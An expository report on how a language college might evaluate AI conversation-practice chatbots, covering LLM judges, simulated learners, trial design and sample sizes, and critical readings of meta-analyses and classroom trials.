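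The developers first tested the judge on 500 prepared dialogues in which the tutor deliberately broke a rule in half of its replies. Three experts checked 100 of these dialogues and found errors in under 1% of the labels. The judge was right in 84.4% of its 3,145 verdicts, against 50% for guessing, and was too strict more than twice as often as it was too lenient. Its accuracy was 100% on emotional intelligence but 77% on giving away information and 72% on adapting explanations, two rules that matter to language teachers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the judge in these dialogues, so the judge may find real tutors' mistakes harder to recognise.

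#### What the college could borrow

Suppose the college tests chatbot B 50 times in each of four situations and uses its recordings to estimate how often each situation occurs with real learners. The figures are invented.

| What the learner does | B's failures | Share of real learners' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Answers clearly | 2 of 50 (4%) | 90% |
| Asks B to repeat | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6% |
| Falls silent | 20 of 50 (40%) | 3% |
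| Changes her mind | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1% |

B fails 62 of the 200 tests, or 31%, but it would fail less often in use. Weighting each situation's failure rate by how common the situation is gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.03 × 40% + 0.01 × 60%, or 6.6%. An ordinary sample of 200 turns would have included about two changes of mind, too few to reveal B's worst problem. Yet 120 role-plays a week with seven learner turns each would include about eight changes of mind, and B would mishandle about five.

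The if-then format suits language practice, but the college needs its own rules. If the learner's words could mean two different things, the chatbot should ask which she meant. If she asks it to repeat something, it should repeat or rephrase it instead of asking something new. Some of the maths rules would do harm. *SIT-Eval* includes a rule that a tutor should not get distracted, but a learner who starts describing her new kitchen to the shop assistant is practising English. Testing how the chatbot responds to silence also requires audio, because a simulated learner that only types can't hesitate.

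### Comparing simulated learners with real ones

A test with simulated learners assumes that they behave like real learners in the ways that matter. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) checks one such behaviour, switching into the first language. The October 2026 version covers 675 conversations in which 39 Korean university students practised spoken English with an AI partner over six weeks. The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash play both learner and partner. They gave the simulated learner only a description of the person to play in one setup, and added a list of reasons why learners switch, with examples, in the other.

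| | Real learners | GPT, description only | Gemini, description only | GPT, with examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner turns with a switch | 7.2% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| Switches within a sentence | 96.2% | 49.0% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 89.2% |
| Switches that refer to Korean culture | 44.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% | 8.6% | 20.8% |
| Switches that correct the partner | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

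Real learners mostly dropped one or two Korean words, usually nouns, into an English sentence. One said "I'm trying to write a" and finished with the Korean for "personal statement". The simulated learners switched about ten times as often, and much more of their Korean was in separate sentences. With the examples, Gemini came close to real learners in where it switched but not in how often, so an evaluator who looked only at the second row would think the problem was nearly solved.

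The last two rows are less certain, because GPT-6.1 Sol assigned the reasons for the simulated switches, and the reasons it assigned to real switches were right only 72.3% of the time. The missing corrections could still matter a lot. When the AI partner confused the Korean word for mustard with one for dumplings, a real learner objected and explained. A simulated learner who never objects might accept the glass kettle that chatbot A offers, and the college would then record a successful sale.

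The simulated partner may also have misunderstood less, leaving little to correct. Real learners' speech had to pass through a speech recogniser, which causes misunderstandings that a typed simulation avoids. The best of the 11 recognisers that Park and colleagues tested had an error rate of 20.5% on utterances with a switch, and none got below 57.8% on the switched words.

Other studies have found simulated people too articulate and too polite. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and found the students' language too complex and their emotional responses lacking. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulated customers hedged and softened their messages, while real ones were more direct and often confrontational when a service had failed. A simulated customer with a broken kettle may therefore never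 say "You must give me my money", in which case the college won't find out how A responds.

The college can use its own recordings to test how realistic a simulated learner is. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares simulated replies with what students said next in 2,000 tutoring dialogues, on six things including the kind of move, the errors, the language and how tutors respond. For the kettle exercise, the simulator could receive the first four turns of a recorded role-play and write the fifth. A teacher would then compare that turn with the real learner's for length, mistakes and purpose, over enough role-plays to show a pattern.

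### Simulated learners who know too much

A language model that plays a beginner still has all its knowledge, and some of it shows in its replies. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) call this competence leakage in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*. They studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, whose instructions specified what each pupil knew and misunderstood. The study can't show how common the problem is, because people had already found at least one departure from the instructions in every conversation. In most of the departures in the subtraction and science lessons, the pupil knew too much. This was true of a little under half of the departures in the simplest lesson, on addition.

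The researchers then took moments when a simulated pupil had shown knowledge it was not supposed to have, and gave the same prompts to five model configurations. With GPT-5.3-chat, the fault recurred in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when the teacher's question was given alone, and in 70% to 90% when it was part of a conversation. In science, the rate rose from 21.6% for questions given alone to between 33.3% and 47.1% in conversation. More capable models generally showed the fault less often, but GPT-5.5 showed it slightly more often in conversation when it reasoned for longer.

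The equivalent in language practice would be a simulated A2 learner that isn't supposed to know "pop" but responds perfectly to "shall I just pop the refund back on your card?", which would make the chatbot's language seem suitable. A quick vocabulary quiz might not catch the problem, because leakage was usually lowest on isolated questions. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if it states what the learner knows and how that changes. The prompt "You are an A2 learner" leaves nearly all of this to the model. The college could supply the course's word list and typical mistakes, then check in long conversations whether the simulator keeps to them.

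### Training a simulator on learners' records

Another approach is to train the simulator on real learners' work. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for chess, maths and written English. For English, they first trained a small open model on essays and teachers' corrections from 200 learners, to teach it what learners have in common. They then made 15 copies and trained each on about 73 records from a different learner outside that group.

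| Written English, 15 learners | Untrained small model | GPT-5.4 | Trained simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the learner's rate and types of error | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Correct revision after a teacher's feedback | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |

GPT-5.4 received each learner's profile but matched the learner's errors no better than the untrained small model did. Training improved the match, but at 0.562 out of 1 it is still rough.

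The second measure needs more caution because it rewards a simulator for producing the teacher's correction, whatever the real learner did next. A simulated learner that accepted every correction would get full marks, and a tutor tested on it would seem to teach very well. But pupils in the Montreal classrooms corrected their mistakes after only 18% of recasts.

Yang and colleagues also used a trained simulator to improve a chess tutor, and experienced players judged the tutor's responses. They found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of them, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The better tutor's training also included separate scores for factual accuracy and teaching style, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Nobody has shown the same for spoken language practice. The college has sixty learners and a few role-plays from each,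 which is far too little data to train its own simulator.

### Where simulation is enough

Simulation is best at finding faults. If chatbot A goes back on its promise about the receipt in 6 of 50 simulated role-plays, the transcripts show that this fault can occur. Once a teacher has checked that the simulated learner said nothing a real one wouldn't, the vendor can start work on the fault. Finding no faults in 50 role-plays is much weaker evidence, because the simulated learner may have been too polite or too fluent to cause one.

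The college can also use simulation to screen out a chatbot that leaves its role or reveals the role card, and to rerun the same situations after an update. It needs real learners to find out how often a fault occurs in practice, whether an A2 learner understands the offer and has enough time to think, and whether the recogniser works with her accent. No simulation can show whether she will keep practising or whether she can then return a kettle when talking to a person.

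Comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one, falls between these cases. Before the college relies on simulated learners for this, it can try them on a difference it has already measured. In its invented trial, learners stated or chose 40% of the facts themselves with the original version of A, and 60% with the version told to wait. If simulated learners volunteer 90% of the facts to both versions, they are too forthcoming to reveal that A does the learner's work.

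## Testing whether learners benefit, and why high scores may not carry over to class

After eight weeks of practice, a learner may finish the kettle exercise with chatbot B every time. She may have become better at complaining in English, or she may have learned that B always asks about the fault first and offers her two options if she stays silent. The college can only find out which by testing her without the chatbot.

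In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), two groups of students learning mathematical proof got access to an AI tutor called GPTutor, one group earlier than the other. While only the first group had access, it scored about 2.7 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework. The gap was no longer significant once both groups had access, and the benefit did not carry over to exams. Chatbot A could produce the same pattern. Its learners only have to agree to a refund, so they will complete more role-plays than they could manage at a real counter.

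### Designing a fair test

The college claims that adults who practise with the chatbot at home for ten minutes twice a week for eight weeks will get better at speaking to a real person when they return a purchase. If learners choose whether to use the chatbot, the keener ones will probably sign up, and they might have improved anyway. Drawing lots to decide who uses it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Because the practice happens at home, the college can draw lots within each class, so that both groups have the same teachers.

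What a trial measures depends on its comparison group. Suppose, using invented figures, that eight weeks of practice with a classmate has an effect of d = 0.4 compared with no practice, and the same time with a chatbot has an effect of 0.5. A trial comparing the chatbot with no practice would show an effect of 0.5, which applies to practice at home. A trial comparing it with equal time with a classmate would show an effect of 0.1, which applies to replacing pair work in lessons.

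For the final test, each learner should return something she has not practised with, such as boots with a broken zip, to a person who does not know which group she was in. That person needs fixed rules about when to help, or nervous learners will get more hints. Teachers who also don't know the groups can then score the recordings with the college's task-completion sheet. A written test would be cheaper but could miss most of the benefit. Wang, Bibauw and colleagues (2026), in *Hype or hope?*, combined 67 studies of conversation practice with machines and found effects about 2.5 times larger when the test used the same mode as the practice.

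Learners may do well on a test that closely resembles the practice simply because the format is familiar. In *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* (2025), the average effect was 0.98 on tests that researchers had developed themselves and 0.56 on standardised ones. However, a standardised speaking test may be too broad to detect gains from 160 minutes of practice at returning things to shops. The college could use both kinds of test and decide beforehand that the unrehearsed return task is its main measure.

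A study of whether learners benefit from a chatbot should repeat its language test about a month later, after a period without the chatbot, to see whether the gains last. It should also test everyone assigned to the chatbot, including anyone who stopped using it partway through. Otherwise, it would compare only the most persistent chatbot users with everyone in the group that learned without it.

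#### Reading a study against these requirements

Mousazadeh (2026), in *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency*, reports a study of 380 Iranian learners at A2 to B1, the college's own range. In three half-hour sessions a week for eight weeks, half practised speaking with ChatGPT and half did the same tasks with human partners. Two raters who did not know which group each learner was in scored recorded interviews from 0 to 20. The design is better than most because practice time was equal and the test was a spoken interview. The reported advantage for ChatGPT is very large (d = 1.20).

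But Mousazadeh did not assign learners at random or test them again later. ChatGPT also corrected mistakes immediately, which a classmate at A2 can rarely do, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the corrections.

The reported gains are also inconsistent. The abstract gives average gains of 2.90 points with ChatGPT and 0.75 with a partner, while the results section gives 2.35 and 0.50. The 2.90 can't be right, because women in the ChatGPT group gained 2.50 on average and men gained 2.20. The effect size is also calculated in an unusual way. It divides the difference between the groups' average gains by the spread of learners' gains, about 1.6 points, instead of the spread of their scores before practice, which was 2.85. Using the spread of scores, the 1.85-point difference in the results section gives an effect of 0.65. That would still be a good result,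 but it is about half the figure a reader would take from the abstract.

### How many learners a trial needs

For two equal groups, the approximate number of learners needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. For d = 0.3, the trial needs 175 learners per group. If scores on a 20-point role play have a standard deviation of 4, that is enough to detect a difference of 1.2 points.

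Trials often assign whole classes instead of individuals, which takes many more learners. Members of a class share a teacher and a timetable, so their results resemble each other and twenty classmates provide less information than twenty strangers. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With m learners per class, the required number grows by this factor:

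1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For classes of 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 508 learners, or 26 classes. Doubling the class size to 40 would only reduce the number of classes to 22 per group.

The college has sixty learners. Assigning them individually, it could detect only large effects.

| Plan | Learners per group | Smallest effect detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, chatbot B and no chatbot | 20 | 0.89 |
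| One chatbot and no chatbot | 30 | 0.72 |
| One chatbot and no chatbot, adjusted for a speaking test before the trial | 30 | 0.52 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between learners' scores before and after. Adjusting for the earlier test then removes about half of the variation that makes the effect hard to detect, which is well worth one extra role play per learner. All three rows assume that no learners drop out.

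The college originally planned to compare A and B with each other and with no chatbot, but sixty learners are far too few for that. The difference between two chatbots is probably smaller than that between a chatbot and no practice. The college would do better to use its other evidence to choose between A and B, and then test only the one it chooses.

Small trials also tend to overestimate effects. With 30 learners per group, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured effect size (d) is above about 0.5. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in favour of the chatbot will be at least two thirds too high. Journals that prefer significant results will mostly publish these overestimates. This may partly explain why *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* found an average effect of 1.22 in small samples and about 0.5 in medium and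 large ones.

### What the combined studies show

A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in *Review of Education* averaged the results of 48 controlled studies on generative AI and language learning, with 5,196 participants and 67 effect sizes. The average effect was g = 0.76. The effect was largest for speaking (1.48), followed by vocabulary (0.66) and writing (0.61), and was not significant for reading. *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?* (Pedro, 2026) examines the meta-analysis in detail.

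A few extreme results raised the averages a lot. The three largest effects were 5.70, 5.16 and 4.56. On the college's 20-point role play, with a standard deviation of 4, an effect of 5.70 would mean a lead of nearly 23 points, more than the whole scale. Such values can come from an unusually uniform group, or from a mistake such as dividing by the standard error instead of the standard deviation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the outliers, the average effect fell to 0.57 overall and 0.65 for speaking.

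Results still varied widely among the remaining studies. I², the share of variation due to differences between studies rather than chance, was 92.64%. The studies differed in their learners, tests and uses of AI. I² does not show how wide the range of effects is, but *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development* gives enough detail to estimate it for an older set of 16 speaking studies. Their average effect was 0.61, and the standard deviation of the underlying effects was about 0.62. If those effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between −0.6 and 1.8, and about one in six is below zero. A college's own chatbot could easily have a smaller effect than the average.

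Unequal comparison groups are harder to correct for than outliers. Pedro describes how this problem typically arises in studies of writing. One group gets feedback from ChatGPT and revises several times, while the other writes the same text without comparable help. A difference between the groups may show only that feedback and revision are useful. Removing extreme results doesn't fix this, because a moderate effect can come from an equally unfair comparison. Zhang and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias, but Pedro could not find a separate average for the studies with a lower risk.

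Only 25 of the 48 studies assigned learners at random, 13 used standardised tests, and four tested learners again later. The 0.57 is therefore best read as the typical short-term advantage that published studies found for students with AI support over students who often had less support overall.

#### Older and newer chatbots

A 2022 meta-analysis of dialogue systems by Bibauw and colleagues could not compare generative AI with older chatbots and did not examine what the comparison groups were doing. *Hype or hope?*, which Bibauw co-wrote, updates it with studies from 2011 to 2025. Other meta-analyses include Li, Wang and Yang (2025), which covers generative AI chatbots for second languages, and *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes* (2026), which reports language skills as one of several outcomes.

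| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 48 studies of generative AI in language learning | 0.76, or 0.57 without outliers |
| Li, Wang and Yang | 41 studies of generative AI chatbots in language learning | 0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | 67 studies of conversation with chatbots, robots and virtual characters | 0.61 |
| *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems* | 16 studies of dialogue systems and speaking | 0.61 |
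| *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes* | Language skills, within 57 studies of undergraduates | 2.33 |

Four of the five figures are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share many weaknesses and probably draw on some of the same studies. The fifth is more impressive, so a vendor could choose to quote that one.

In the update, chatbots built on large language models had an average effect of 0.64, barely above the overall 0.61, and the type of technology made no significant difference. These chatbots converse far better than the keyword-matching chatbots of ten years ago. If better conversation led directly to more learning, the gap would probably be larger, although differences in learners and tests could be hiding a larger one.

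Wang and colleagues also found larger effects on delayed tests (0.92) than on immediate ones (0.58). Studies with a delayed test may differ from the rest in other ways, such as longer or better-planned practice, so this result does not show that learners kept improving after they stopped practising.

#### An audit of the field

The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026) counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics, invented references and studies that had not measured the effect of AI on learning. In one such study, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions. A journal has since retracted one of the meta-analyses.

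O'Neill is now combining the results of 44 well-designed experiments. In preliminary calculations, the effects range from very helpful to very harmful and average roughly zero. Another team's paper, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about the published research and found severe publication bias in 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses.

Both projects cover AI in every subject, and an average over essay writing, maths homework and conversation practice is weak evidence about any one of them. The projects are still a reason for the college to look at individual trials, where it can check what each group did.

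### One session with 160 learners

In *LLM chatbots as a language practice tool*, Tyen, Caines and Buttery (2024) recruited 160 English learners online for a single session of at least 15 minutes. They randomly assigned half to chat in writing with BlenderBot and half to read a conversation between two copies of it. In both groups, they adjusted the chatbot's language to some learners' CEFR level and let some click on words for definitions.

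More than half of those who chatted agreed that they felt more confident about chatting with real people, and 72% expected to after more practice. Most did not think they had learned new grammar. Tyen and colleagues conclude that chatbot practice can improve self-confidence, but the answers from participants who read instead of chatting weaken this conclusion. They enjoyed the session less, but their answers about confidence and learning did not differ significantly from those of the participants who chatted. Any short activity in English might have had the same effect, or participants may have given encouraging answers to researchers who were paying them.

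Adjusting the difficulty often made BlenderBot's language harder, because it writes at about B1 by default and many of the participants were above that level. An A2 learner would need it to write more simply. After the adjustment, more learners called the language "a bit difficult", but there was no increase in those who called it too difficult, and none of the other survey answers changed significantly. Tyen and colleagues think that slightly difficult language helps people learn, but they did not test learning.

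Learners with lower test scores were more interested in continuing (a correlation of −0.37), which is encouraging for A2 to B1 learners. Learners clicked on words in 11.3% of the messages they had flagged as too difficult, compared with 2.2% of the others, so clicks can help locate hard language in a text chatbot. A lack of clicks is weak evidence that a message was easy, since only 33 of the 80 learners with the dictionary ever used it.

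### Randomised trials in schools

Good trials of AI in schools are still scarce. In November 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The best-known one on language learning is the World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), which studied an after-school programme in nine secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery among student volunteers decided who could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4. A teacher introduced each topic from the English curriculum, supplied the first prompt and walked around the room to keep pairs on task.

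The winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others in English, and 0.21 higher on the school's own end-of-term exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. The exam result is more convincing because the researchers did not write the exam.

The trial compared up to 18 hours of extra supervised English with no extra English for the students who lost the lottery, so a similar programme with workbooks might also have helped. The researchers' test used multiple-choice questions on paper and did not require students to hold a conversation. The result supports after-school English with a chatbot and a teacher, but it is weak evidence that chatbots help adults who practise speaking alone at home.

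The size of the effect is also in doubt. Of the 657 students who won a place, 422 took the final test, compared with 337 of the 671 who didn't. De Simone and colleagues checked whether this uneven loss could explain the result and found that the effect stayed positive. Excluding one large school mattered more, reducing the effect on the whole test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attribute this drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly widens the margin of error and would not be expected to halve the estimate.

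Their forecast of a gain of up to 2.2 standard deviations over a full school year needs even more caution. They estimated that each day of attendance added 0.031 standard deviations and multiplied this by 72 days. The trial had only 12 sessions, so it can't show that a 72nd session would help as much as the 10th.

Trials in maths have run for longer and with closer supervision. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. Assignment to Khanmigo raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, and a full year of active use was estimated to raise it by 0.14. A trial that assigns learners individually would need about 3,200 per group to detect an effect of 0.07 standard deviations.

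In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students whose tutor used the AI did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. But expert tutors read every message the AI drafted, approved 76.4% of them with at most a character or two changed, and edited the rest more heavily. The trial tested an AI writing drafts for a qualified tutor, so its results may not carry over to a college that gives learners the AI alone.

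### From benchmark score to classroom use

Vendors often argue that a chatbot's high benchmark score will lead to good conversations, then to active learners, then to better English, and finally to a successful course, but each of these steps can fail separately.

A score from a benchmark such as L2-Bench describes the underlying model, and the finished product may converse worse or better.

A chatbot may also converse well without the learner doing anything useful. Scheinberg and colleagues found that learners of German borrowed more grammatical patterns from the AI than from a classmate, but spoke for a smaller share of the time. Whether that is progress depends on what they were supposed to practise. Learners may also not notice an improvement that raises a benchmark score. In the *TACT* study, training raised a tutor's test score about three times as much as it raised learners' ratings.

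Useful activity may produce no lasting gain, as with GPTutor's homework. Nobody tested the learners of German later to see whether they had kept the patterns they borrowed.

A chatbot that can teach people may still achieve little in an ordinary course, most often because learners stop using it. Students in the Nigerian trial attended 72% of sessions on average, although they had volunteered and a teacher expected them. Adults at home have neither incentive to continue. Bibauw and colleagues noted that curiosity about older chatbots faded quickly when conversations had no goal. Today's more fluent chatbots may hold attention longer, but the college should check. If practice improves results by 0.3 standard deviations for those who do it and half the learners stop at once, the average effect is only 0.15. Detecting this smaller effect would take about 700 learners per group instead of 175.

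#### What regular use requires

Teachers' time is easy to leave out of a budget because the software seems to replace it. In Nigeria, teachers had three days of training, a handbook, session plans and a group chat for problems, but still struggled at first to get students' accounts working. Power cuts and internet failures also interrupted sessions. A college with good broadband will have fewer of these problems, but someone will still have to reset passwords and help learners whose microphones do not work.

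The exercises must also fit the course. De Simone and colleagues matched every session to what students were covering in class that week, which may help explain the gain on the school exam. If the college's course reaches shopping in week nine but the chatbot starts with it in week one, learners will face "refund" and "receipt" before the class has covered those words.

The cost per active learner can be much higher than the licence price per learner. Suppose chatbot B costs £3,000 a year for 60 learners, or £50 each, and a teacher spends 30 paid hours on support at £40 an hour, bringing the total to £4,200. If only 20 learners still practise after the first month, the college is paying £210 for each of them. These figures are invented, but the calculation is worth doing with real ones before renewing a licence.

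Privacy matters more with voice than with text, since a recording can identify the speaker. Tyen and colleagues warned participants not to give personal information even if the chatbot asked for it, and told them that researchers would read the messages. The college needs to give similar notice in languages its learners can read. It should ask both vendors where they keep recordings, for how long, and whether they train models on them. Role cards can supply an invented name and address, so that learners don't have to give their own in tasks such as returning a kettle. Learners who refuse to be recorded need another way to practise.

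The product may change before evidence about it is published. The Nigerian programme ran in June and July 2024, and its results were published the following May. Mousazadeh's study, published in November 2026, used a version of GPT-4 from January 2025. A newer model is usually more capable, but it may talk more, correct more often or give help sooner, and any of these could change what learners do. The college should ask for notice of major updates so it knows when to repeat its checks.

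### What a small school can do instead

A school that can't recruit hundreds of learners can start by measuring use. VoxDev, a site on development economics, advises checking early signs, such as whether students reach 30 minutes a week, before paying for a large trial, because test scores are unlikely to improve if use stays low. The college's claim assumes 20 minutes a week. If most learners are using the tool for less than 10 minutes a week by week four, the college can stop the evaluation and find out why without testing anyone's speaking.

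If the learners do practise, the college can stagger access, as the GPTutor study did, by drawing lots to give 30 learners the chatbot this term and the other 30 the same chatbot later. The second group serves as a comparison while it waits, and the lottery is easier to accept because everyone gets the chatbot in the end.

| Weeks | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Returns an item to a person | Returns an item to a person |
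| 1–8 | Practises with the chatbot | Attends class as usual |
| 9 | Returns a new item | Returns a new item |
| 10–13 | Attends class as usual | Attends class as usual |
| 14 | Returns another new item | Returns another new item |
| From 15 | May use the chatbot again | Practises with the chatbot |

The second group has to wait until week 15 because the comparison ends as soon as that group starts practising. Teachers should also ask both groups what else they did, since a learner without the chatbot may use ChatGPT at home. In Nigeria, some students who lost the lottery attended the sessions anyway because teachers were unwilling to turn them away.

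Suppose that in week 9 the first group scores one point higher out of 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The effect is d = 0.25, with a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 0.76, which is roughly one point lower to three points higher. The college could not tell from this result whether the chatbot works. Adjusting for the first role play would narrow the interval, though probably not enough to exclude zero.

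The recordings are still useful. If learners in the first group now open with a clear complaint while the others wait for the assistant to ask, teachers can hear the difference and look for what in the practice might have caused it. Teachers can also hear whether the first group has picked up "Same again, no problem" from chatbot A and uses it in the wrong place.

The college could also share its role cards, rules for the assistant and scoring sheet with other colleges. If six colleges each randomly assigned sixty learners to two equal groups and used the same test, they would have 180 learners per group in total. That would be enough to detect an effect size of 0.3 if nearly everyone came back for the test.
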